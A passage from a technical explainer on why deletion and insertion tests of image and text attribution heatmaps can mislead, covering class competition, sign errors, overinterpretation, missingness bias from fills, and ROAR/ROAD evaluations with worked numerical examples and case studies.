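Removing a region can also raise confidence when a signed map correctly shows that the region supports the predicted class. Suppose a classifier choosing between "dog" and "cat" gives a picture a logit of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and a patch of fur contributes 0.5 to the dog logit and 1.5 to the cat logit. Removing the patch lowers both logits but widens the gap between them from 1 to 2, so confidence in "dog" rises.

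| | Dog logit | Cat logit | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact picture | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Fur removed | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.881 |

A map of the dog logit correctly gives the fur a score of +0.5, because removing the fur lowers that logit by 0.5. The dog probability still rises, because removing the fur also lowers the cat logit by 1.5.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, show how loosely a map of one logit constrains the probabilities. Adding the same number $a$ to every logit has no effect on the softmax:

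$$\frac{e^{z_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + a}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a network with one final linear layer and no bias term, the HiResCAM map for a class adds up to that class's logit. Adding the same map $M$ to the maps of all the classes shifts every logit equally, so the probabilities don't change, even if $M$ is bright in a corner that was dark before. Two networks with identical probabilities could therefore have very different logit maps. This doesn't make the logit map of a particular trained network wrong, since that network's logits are fixed.

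They propose mapping the difference between two classes, which cancels $M$. With $A_k$ for the HiResCAM map of class $k$:

$$C_{(k,k')} = A_k - A_{k'}, \qquad p_k = \left(\sum_{k'} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} \big(C_{(k,k')}\big)_{ij}\Big)\right)^{-1}$$

For the fur, the difference between "dog" and "cat" is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which correctly predicts the rise.

With many classes, there is one difference map per rival. Setpal and Liu also define a summary that subtracts the average map of all classes, but it can again highlight a region whose removal raises confidence. If the example had eight more classes, each with a logit of −5 and no contribution from the fur, the fur's average contribution over the ten classes would be 0.2 and its summary score would be 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Removing the fur would still raise the probability of "dog" from 0.727 to 0.872, because "cat" is the only rival with a non-negligible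 probability.

Weighting each class by its probability solves this. If a region adds $a_j$ to the logit of class $j$, its effect on the logarithm of $p_k$ is, for small contributions, about

$$a_k - \sum_j p_j a_j$$

This gives the fur about −0.26, which has the right sign. A gradient taken from the softmax probability includes this weighting automatically. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) endorses starting from the softmax for this reason and extends the approach to vision transformers.

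*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already described pixels that support both the predicted class and a rival, and proposed comparing the maps of all labels to filter out incidental features. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), maps of logits and maps of probabilities differed less as the number of classes grew. The two maps can still differ substantially for a picture with one close rival class, as the ten-class example shows.

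### Maps that belong to no class, or to the wrong one

Some maps, such as those from Eigen-CAM and attention rollout, don't depend on the class whose confidence the tester measures, and guided backpropagation maps hardly do. Suppose two parts of a picture add 3 and 2 to the dog logit, and a third adds 4 to the cat logit. A map of overall activity gives them values of 3, 2 and 4, so the evidence for "cat" is brightest. Removing that part leaves the dog logit at 5 but lowers the cat logit from 4 to 0, so the probability of "dog" rises from 0.731 to 0.993.

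Even methods that take a class as input can highlight many of the same pixels for different classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed maps for each picture's two highest-scoring classes and measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels overlapped. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. Most of the five widely used methods they tested, all related to Grad-CAM, failed across four convolutional architectures and two datasets.

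The maps for the two highest-scoring classes can correctly overlap a lot. These classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the network may recognise both by the face. Even then, the maps don't show whether the face favours one breed over the other.

CASE takes the gradient for the explained class and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient for the classes most often confused with it. Its maps overlapped less than those of the other methods, and removing its brightest pixels lowered confidence by a competitive amount.

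CASE's method differs from subtracting the rival's map, and it doesn't always fix class competition. In the two-class fur example, suppose one filter responds only to the fur and another only to the rest of the picture, each with a strength of 1. Their weights, in that order, are (0.5, 1.5) for "dog" and (1.5, −0.5) for "cat". These vectors are perpendicular, so CASE subtracts nothing and still highlights the fur as support for "dog".

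A tester can also accidentally use a map for the correct label while measuring confidence in the predicted class. These classes differ on every misclassified picture. The map may then highlight real evidence for the correct label, and removing that evidence should make the classifier more confident in its mistake.

### When a signed score has the wrong sign

In the remaining cases, the method gives a region a positive score for the right class, and removing the region raises that class's own logit. Grad-CAM's averaging can cause this, as it did in the earlier two-cell network, where the brightest cell had a negative weight.

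Gradients can also have the wrong sign because they describe only tiny changes. Take a score that depends on one feature:

$$s(x) = 3x^2 - 4x$$

At $x = 1$ the gradient is 2, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives +2. But removing the feature raises the score from $s(1) = -1$ to $s(0) = 0$. As $x$ decreases from 1, the score falls at first, then climbs above its starting value.

Integrated Gradients follows the whole path from 0 to 1 and correctly gives this feature −1. With several features, however, it can give a positive score to one whose removal raises the output. Let $x_1$ stand for "good" and $x_2$ for "not" in a score for positive sentiment:

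$$s(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_1x_2$$

For "not good", the score is −1. Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley calculation both attribute +0.5 to "good" and −1.5 to "not". Removing "good" raises the score from −1 to 0, even though its attribution is positive. The attribution is correctly calculated as the average of two effects, since "good" adds 2 when it stands alone and subtracts 1 when "not" is present.

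In Liu and colleagues' test, the violation rate for Integrated Gradients ranged from 4% on a model that answers questions about pictures to 23% on a text classifier. Those figures can include such averages as well as genuine sign errors, and class competition may raise them because the test measures softmax confidence. For almost all the methods tested, the rate rose as the researchers added nonlinear layers to the text models.

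### Classifiers that stay confident without the content

A classifier sometimes remains confident after a removal that leaves people no basis for a prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by deleting words one at a time. They defined a word's importance as the fall in confidence when it is removed, and estimated it from the gradient. At each step they deleted a word of low importance, and they stopped before the prediction changed. They searched over several deletion orders to find the shortest inputs that kept the prediction the same.

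They used three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, a model answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and confidence in the same correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

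People did much worse on the reduced inputs. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1% to 40.6% on VQA. On SNLI it fell from 76.4% to 27.7% for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but only from 55.4% to 52.7% for neutral pairs. When people were shown a reduced input beside one with words deleted at random, they chose each about equally often on most tasks.

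Some of the rises in confidence are unsurprising, because the procedure deletes the words with the lowest scores, including any that were lowering confidence. It also searches for short inputs that preserve the prediction, so the experiment shows only that such inputs exist. It does not show that confidence usually stays high when the most important words are removed.

An odd-looking explanation can be right about the classifier. One SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gives the practice sites of two teams. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. Removing it leaves no way to tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer. Its confidence in the answer's first word rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and its confidence in the last word fell from 0.89 to 0.88. A heatmap that highlighted "Broncos"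 would look sensible, but it would mark a word that had no effect on the answer. As Feng and colleagues argue, the fault here lies with the model.

They then trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but the average length of a shortened SQuAD question rose from 2.27 words to 4.97. The Tesla question, which had been cut to "Did", could now be cut only to "spend Astor money on ?". The definition of importance did not change, so the difference came from the model.

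### Small sets of pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same behaviour in image classifiers. They took tiny pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced confidence least until only 5% remained, about 51 of 1,024 pixels. One network, a ResNet20, classified 92.5% of the pictures correctly both before and after masking. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

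The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels alone than on the full pictures, by an average of 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 for three architectures. Four people who tried to classify pictures showing only the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9.14% of the picture to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border, and for one picture of a pizza they lay mainly on the plate and the table.

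Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in patterns that mean nothing to people. They argue that a faithful explanation should show these patterns if the classifier relies on them, and that an explanation favouring sensible-looking regions instead would mislead its users.

But a set of pixels can be enough for a prediction without being what the classifier used. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) ran a gradient-based search of this kind on vision transformers, with four random pictures and five random labels. For every combination, the search found pixels that made the model predict the random label, such as "shovel", with over 90% confidence. Those pixels can't explain the model's original decision about the picture.

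Carter and colleagues found partial evidence against this reading of their subsets. New networks trained only on the 5% subsets classified unseen subsets about as accurately as ordinary networks classify full pictures, so the subsets contain a pattern that generalises. However, the first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the new networks could have inferred that prediction from the pixels' positions. The pizza example therefore shows that the plate and table are enough for the first network's classification, but not that it ignores the pizza when given the whole picture.

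### Newer language and vision-language models

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found related behaviour in much larger models. It removed text from prompts that contain worked examples, as long as the content of the model's output stayed the same. On average, it could remove 85.8% of the characters for Llama-3.3-70B and 51.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Worked examples often repeat each other, so part of this effect comes from redundancy in the prompts rather than from models answering without evidence.

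*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead deleted words from the user's question in order of importance. Even with most of the question gone, the confidence that Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 stated in their answers changed by less than 15%. Stated confidence is part of the generated text, so it may not follow the softmax probability that Feng and colleagues tracked.

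Models that take both pictures and text can still answer as if the picture were there after it has been removed entirely. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that the descriptions these models wrote in their reasoning without a picture looked no different from those they wrote with one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the picture, because the answer given with the picture can't show by itself whether the model used it.

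In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the picture on 46.1% of questions. This overstates what a single model can do, because five independent models that were each right on about 12% of questions would reach the same figure. Across ten subject areas, including the picture raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. A heatmap over the picture would be hard to trust in the areas where the picture added almost nothing.

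A word that looks irrelevant can also affect the output. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a sentence in which Qwen-3.5-4B's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Removing an "and" 17 words earlier made "significant" the most likely, at 12.1%. When asked, the model had classified the "and" as irrelevant. The probabilities are low and close together, so the removal caused only a small shift between near-equal options, but a heatmap that highlighted the "and" would have been correct.

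### Late rises on wrong predictions

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* reports an insertion curve averaged over 500 ImageNet pictures. Confidence levels off once about half the pixels are restored, then rises slightly as the last 20%, which the mask ranks as least important, are added. In individual pictures, these late rises typically occurred on incorrect predictions, though the paper gives no count.

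The paper suggests that the last pixels restored often complete the outlines between objects and background. Confidence could also rise because the network that produces the masks learns from the correct labels, while the curve shows the probability of the predicted class, which may be wrong. In another experiment in the same paper, an ordinary network labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. If a mask kept the bird, and the beach was restored last, confidence in "sea lion" could rise at the end of the insertion curve. Removing the bird first in a deletion test with the same ranking could also raise that confidence.

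Carter and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it took fewer pixels to sustain a wrong prediction than a correct one, even though the networks were less confident when they were wrong. A map that covers the main object could easily miss those few pixels. Testers should therefore report correct and incorrect predictions separately, or at least state which class each map explains.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

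Plotting the logit beside the probability shows whether a rise in confidence came from the explained class or from its rivals. With many classes, a single number can stand for all the rivals of class $k$:

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - r_k, \qquad r_k = \ln\sum_{j \ne k} e^{z_j}$$

Confidence rises exactly when $z_k - r_k$ increases. With two classes, $r_k$ is the other logit. The table shows the expected pattern for the simplest version of each case.

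| Cause | Explained logit $z_k$ | Rivals $r_k$ | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned score | Rises | Little change | The signed score is negative |
| Class competition | Falls | Fall further | The class's map minus the rival's is negative |
| Map of no class or another class | Little change | Fall | The rival's map marks the same region |
| Sign error | Rises | Little change | The signed score is positive |

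The logit alone is no safer a measure than the probability. If a removal raises the dog logit from 2 to 3 and the cat logit from 1 to 2, a plot of the dog logit shows a wrong-way highlight, although the probability of "dog" stays at 0.731. Unlike $r_k$, a separate plot of the strongest rival's logit also shows which class the region supported.

When removing a region with a positive attribution raises the logit, the attribution can have the wrong sign, or it can be an average over contexts in which the region has different effects, as with "good" in "not good". Repeating the removal with other parts of the input already missing can distinguish the two cases. Once "not" is gone, removing "good" lowers the classifier's score from 2 to 0, so the positive attribution reflects a real effect. In the one-feature example, the +2 is wrong because there is no other context in which the feature could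 help.

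## When the removal, not the explanation, causes the result

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so nobody can simply take a region out of a picture. Covering the region removes what it showed and adds something else, and the classifier responds to both changes. Suppose $x_{-R}$ is an ideal picture without the region's evidence but otherwise unchanged. The removal effect then splits into two parts:

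$$\Delta_c(R) = \underbrace{s_c(x) - s_c(x_{-R})}_{\text{effect of losing the content}} + \underbrace{s_c(x_{-R}) - s_c(x_R)}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

The test is meant to measure the effect of losing a region's content, but no picture exists with only that content removed, so it measures the sum of that effect and the effect of the fill. If a black square lowers the logit by 1.5 wherever it is placed, covering an unused region lowers the logit by 1.5, and a mistaken highlight looks correct. If the fill instead raises the logit by 2, a region that contributes 2 appears to have no effect, and covering one that contributes 1 raises the logit by 1.

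### What black squares do to a classifier

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 then labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they had covered. They call this effect missingness bias.

To measure it, they blacked out 16 × 16 pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture covered at random, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least salient squares first, which suggests that the black squares themselves did more damage than the loss of evidence. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

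The bias could also cause a classifier's confidence to rise when a highlighted region is removed. For example, covering parts of a crossword photograph with black squares might make the classifier more confident that it shows a crossword, even if those parts contained useful evidence. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

Filling the squares with the mean colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise pictures blurred all over, so a blurred region may keep some of its evidence. Very large squares also did less damage for the area they covered.

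The bias can make a removal test useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues used LIME to rank the squares of each picture for a ResNet and two other networks, and added a random ranking. Blacking out the top squares changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four rankings. LIME also uses masked pictures to compute its scores, so the rankings may have been poor. When the researchers repeated LIME with eight fill colours, the top squares for different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would.

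### Retraining after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new network on images that contain the fill, so that filled test images resemble its training data. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
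3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall counts in the heatmap's favour.

The case for retraining is strong. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed for classification.

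They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and removed the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those features were informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative features.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking under ROAR on three photo datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, did much better.

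The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. However, a fall shows only that the pixels held information about the label that the new network could not recover from the rest of the picture, and the original network may have ignored that information. If accuracy doesn't fall, the new network may have switched to redundant evidence, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out. ROAR also measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a highlighted region in a single picture affected the network's decision.

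### When the mask gives away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the mask itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, and the tester paints the marked pixels black. A retrained network can then use the position of the black patch to get every answer right, so under ROAR the highlighted pixels would appear not to matter.

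They describe the leak with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the picture after the removal:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information about $C$ in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, and $I(C;M)$ is the information about $C$ in the mask. The last term subtracts the information the mask would add once the altered image is known.

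In the left-or-right example, where both sides are equally common, the remaining pixels add no information about the class and the mask holds 1 bit. Black paint makes the mask visible in the picture, so the last term is zero and the full bit remains available. If the fill hid the mask perfectly, the last term would be 1 and no information about the class would remain.

Masks alone can reveal much about a picture's class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on just the masks for CIFAR-10 pictures, without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

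A network that has not been retrained has had no chance to learn this code. But if it already recognises objects by their shape, the mask's outline could still affect its result, because a mask that follows the edge of a bird leaves a bird-shaped silhouette.

### Fills that are harder to notice

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues estimate each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

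Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other and have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise afterwards makes the filled pixels harder to detect. The full procedure, remove and debias (ROAD), uses this fill without retraining the classifier.

The main result is that interpolation made the rankings of attribution methods more consistent. A good method should do well whether the tester removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With interpolation, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed much better when the most important pixels were removed first, with a correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.15. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time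 to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, object that interpolation may leave behind information about the class. For example, if a tester removes scattered pixels from a blue sky, interpolating from the neighbouring pixels restores the blue almost perfectly, so the test shows no effect even if the classifier relies on the sky.

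A generated fill is plausible content that a separate network produces for the removed region. It can avoid both the black square and the smooth smear that interpolation leaves in a large hole. But given an image of a dog without its head, the generator will probably add another dog's head, and the classifier's confidence may not change. The generator could also add evidence for another class. Repeating the test with several generated fills would show how much the result depends on the fill. Rong and colleagues preferred interpolation partly because it doesn't require training a generator, and Hsieh and colleagues left a diffusion-based method out of their comparison because it needs a separate generative model for each type of data.

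Hsieh and colleagues instead take replacement values from an adversarial copy of the input, made with small changes calculated to increase the classifier's error. They compared these values with zeros and interpolation on images, two forms of audio and three forms of brain recordings. In all six cases, the attribution method rated most faithful depended on the replacement values. For images, it was Grad-CAM with zeros or interpolation and SmoothGrad-CAM++ with adversarial values.

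One test of the values used to fill removed regions compares the classifier's accuracy after removing the top and the bottom of a random ranking. The two accuracy curves should overlap, and they generally came closest with adversarial values. This is weak evidence for a fill, because the top 20% and the bottom 20% of a random ranking are both a random 20%, so the expected difference is zero for every fill, including one that ruins the image. An adversarial fill also leaves most of the visible content in place, so it measures how easily changes in a region can mislead the classifier rather than how much the classifier relies on what the region shows.

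### The shape of the random control

A random control of equal area may have a very different shape from the highlighted region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two controls that used no information about the network, on photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

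| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A heatmap that marks one solid area could therefore outperform a scattered control under ROAR without identifying anything important. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more spread out.

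Song and colleagues also processed heatmaps with a simple blur, which cannot add information about the network. The blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its maps made their ROAR results as good as Grad-CAM's.

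Averaging neighbouring scores may improve a noisy heatmap's ranking of regions, because the heatmap can contain useful information that is hard to see in single pixels. Improvement after blurring therefore doesn't prove that the test is wrong. The comparison between the two random controls is stronger evidence, since neither control contains any information to recover.

The bias is probably reversed when the network is not retrained. A retrained network can learn to compensate for scattered gaps, because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what is missing. A fixed network was not trained on such gaps, and they disrupt almost every small patch its filters process. Hooker and colleagues measured the 0.5% accuracy after removing scattered pixels, and Jain and colleagues found less damage with very large squares. Scattered controls may therefore be too easy to beat after retraining and too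 hard to beat without it.

### Training the classifier on masked inputs

A developer can also train the classifier on inputs with missing features before anyone computes a heatmap, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues proposed this in 2021. According to Hsieh and colleagues, F-Fidelity (2025) fine-tunes the classifier with random masks that don't depend on the explanation. These masks carry no information about the class, so the network cannot learn to infer the label from them, which avoids the leak in ROAR.

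Jain and colleagues tested a version of this idea by removing a random half of the squares during training. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions until many more squares had been removed. The four rankings now scored differently on the removal test, and the network's own LIME ranking scored best.

If the developer deploys the network trained this way, the removal test applies to the deployed model. But if the tester fine-tunes a copy only for the test, the objection to ROAR still applies, though less strongly, because the copy may rely on different evidence from the deployed model. Training with half the evidence missing could well encourage a network to use more cues, so that fewer regions affect the decision on their own.

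Some language models already learn from masked text. Steerling-8B, for example, learns to reconstruct words that a special mask token has replaced. Its developers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), state in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this makes a missing word a familiar input by construction. Redundancy remains a problem, because a model trained to guess missing words may infer a removed word from its context and give the same output as before. For other text classifiers, the result can still depend on whether a word is deleted or replaced.

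### Dropping patches inside a transformer

With a vision transformer, the tester can remove the highlighted region more directly, by deleting the tokens for its patches and passing the rest to the attention layers. This works because those layers accept any number of tokens and each token carries a code for its patch's position.

Jain and colleagues compared dropping tokens from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with placing black squares over parts of the image for a ResNet-50. Even with large parts of the picture missing, ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related class. Training it with missing tokens made little difference, which suggests that it already handled them well. The removal test also worked better on ViT-S. Removing regions in the order of the model's own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest, and removing them in random order had little effect.

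In another experiment, they removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the networks still detected. The transformer's list of objects changed less than the ResNet's. Some change could be legitimate, since a person's presence makes a bicycle or a handbag nearby more likely, but that applies to both networks.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of images that a transformer classifies correctly after token removal and a ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking. It concludes that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. The results of Jain and colleagues support the weaker claim that dropping tokens greatly reduces the bias. Their transformer was also less affected by black squares than the ResNet, so part of its advantage comes from the architecture rather than the removal technique.

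The technique doesn't work for convolutional networks, and it can only remove whole patches. A transformer trained only on complete images has also never processed an incomplete set of tokens, and the remaining position encodings still show where the gap is.

### How the fill changed the results for breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues show how much the removal technique can matter within a single transformer. They split 1,022 breast MRI samples by patient and used 116 for testing. The three-class classifier had an accuracy of only 0.57, but it was better at separating malignant samples from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

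The researchers tested seven attribution methods. Five use the gradient for a chosen class: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, and three that weight attention (gradient-weighted attention rollout, Grad-SAM, and GMAR). The other two, last-layer attention and ordinary attention rollout, don't depend on the class.

They used four removal techniques. The black fill set removed patches to ten standard deviations below the mean and the white fill to ten above, both outside the range of the test scans. A third fill used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth technique, attention masking, stopped the transformer from taking information from the removed patches. The table shows the deletion areas (lower is better) for the class-specific methods.

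| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's area hardly changes between black fill and attention masking. Its lead over the random order is larger with attention masking almost entirely because the random order's area rises from 0.355 to 0.512. With black fill, removing any patches seems to destroy the prediction, so the order no longer matters. HiResCAM goes from slightly worse than random with black fill to clearly better with attention masking.

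Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to fixed-intensity fills that are unlike anything in the data. Their results suggest that the choice of intensity matters more than whether it is fixed. The darkest value in the scan is also a constant fill, yet with it Grad-CAM leads random by 0.153, close to its lead of 0.176 with attention masking. Dark areas are normal in MRI scans, so this fill probably resembles the network's training data much more than the artificial black does.

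A larger lead over random removal doesn't by itself mean that a removal technique is more accurate. The better argument for attention masking is that random removal does the least damage with it, even though none of the removed patches' content reaches the prediction. Interpolation could also make random removal look harmless, but only by leaving some of that content in place.

Poolpol and colleagues then asked whether class-specific methods do better because they are given the class that the test will measure. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes and repeated the test with attention masking.

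| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
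| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |

Grad-CAM lost most of its advantage and fell behind plain attention when its maps were averaged across classes. Poolpol and colleagues infer that class-specific methods owe part of their lead to class information, and not just to a better explanation mechanism. But their averaged maps also use absolute gradients, which discard the sign, so Grad-CAM's decline could come from either the averaging or the loss of sign. Taking absolute gradients for a single class would show how much the loss of sign matters. Averaging the signed maps would not separate the two effects, because evidence for one class would cancel evidence against another.

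The study gives two different deletion areas for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445. The lower figure may be a copying error, because it and its confidence interval are identical to Grad-SAM's. The classifier is also weak, which limits the study. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should be faithful to a model however often the model is wrong. That is correct, but when a classifier starts with low confidence, removing regions can lower that confidence less, whatever the ranking.

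### Why heatmaps of diseased leaves did worse than random

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. The network classified 99.52% of the test pictures correctly. They then tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 pictures.

| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
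|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Both heatmaps beat the random order on insertion but did much worse on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so much of it remains after the highlighted area is removed. They consider insertion the more informative test for such pictures.

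Spread-out evidence explains why removing the highlighted area has little effect, but not why removing random pixels has a larger one. If every part of the leaf contributed equally, removing any fifth of it should have about the same effect. Following the heatmaps should even have a slightly larger effect than removing pixels at random, because the heatmaps start on the leaf, while the random order also removes some of the plain background.

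The shape of the removed area could account for the rest of the result. Suppose a leaf has ten equally informative patches, and the classifier's score is the share of intact pixels in its best-preserved patch. Removing pixels in the heatmap's order deletes one whole patch after another, while removing them in random order depletes all the patches at the same rate.

| Share removed | One patch after another | Scattered pixels |
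|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Measured in steps of 10%, the deletion area is 0.95 for the patches and 0.50 for the scattered pixels. The insertion areas are also 0.95 and 0.50, because restoring a single patch is enough for a full score. The patch order therefore looks much worse than random on deletion and much better on insertion, although no patch matters more than any other. The leaf study has the same pattern, so its insertion result is weak evidence that the heatmaps found the right area.

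The results for the random order also suggest that the removal technique is responsible. With the same fill, removing a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70%. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves for a random order should therefore be nearly equal, as they were in the breast study, at 0.512 and 0.505. Mandal and colleagues describe a blurred baseline for both tests but report 0.225 and 0.902. The tests must have differed in something besides direction, most likely the fill. It is common to delete to a constant colour and insert into a blurred picture.

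Their robustness tests make this explanation more plausible. The network's accuracy stayed above 90% through the fourth of five levels of blur. With added pixel noise, it fell to 67.33% at the third level and 20.16% at the fifth. Replacing scattered pixels with a constant colour resembles adding noise, while replacing them with pixels from a blurred copy changes the picture much less. The comparison is indirect, because added noise changes every pixel a little and deletion changes some pixels a lot.

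Damage from scattered pixels therefore better explains the gap on deletion, and spread-out evidence helps explain why the compact holes had so little effect. The heatmaps may also have marked the wrong part of the leaf. To check, a tester could shift or rotate each heatmap while keeping its bright area on the leaf, and use the same fill for both tests. If the moved heatmaps also had deletion areas of about 0.35, the originals would be no better than chance at finding the parts that matter. If the moved ones scored 0.45, the originals would contain information about which parts matter, despite scoring worse than scattered pixels.

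## How common these failures are

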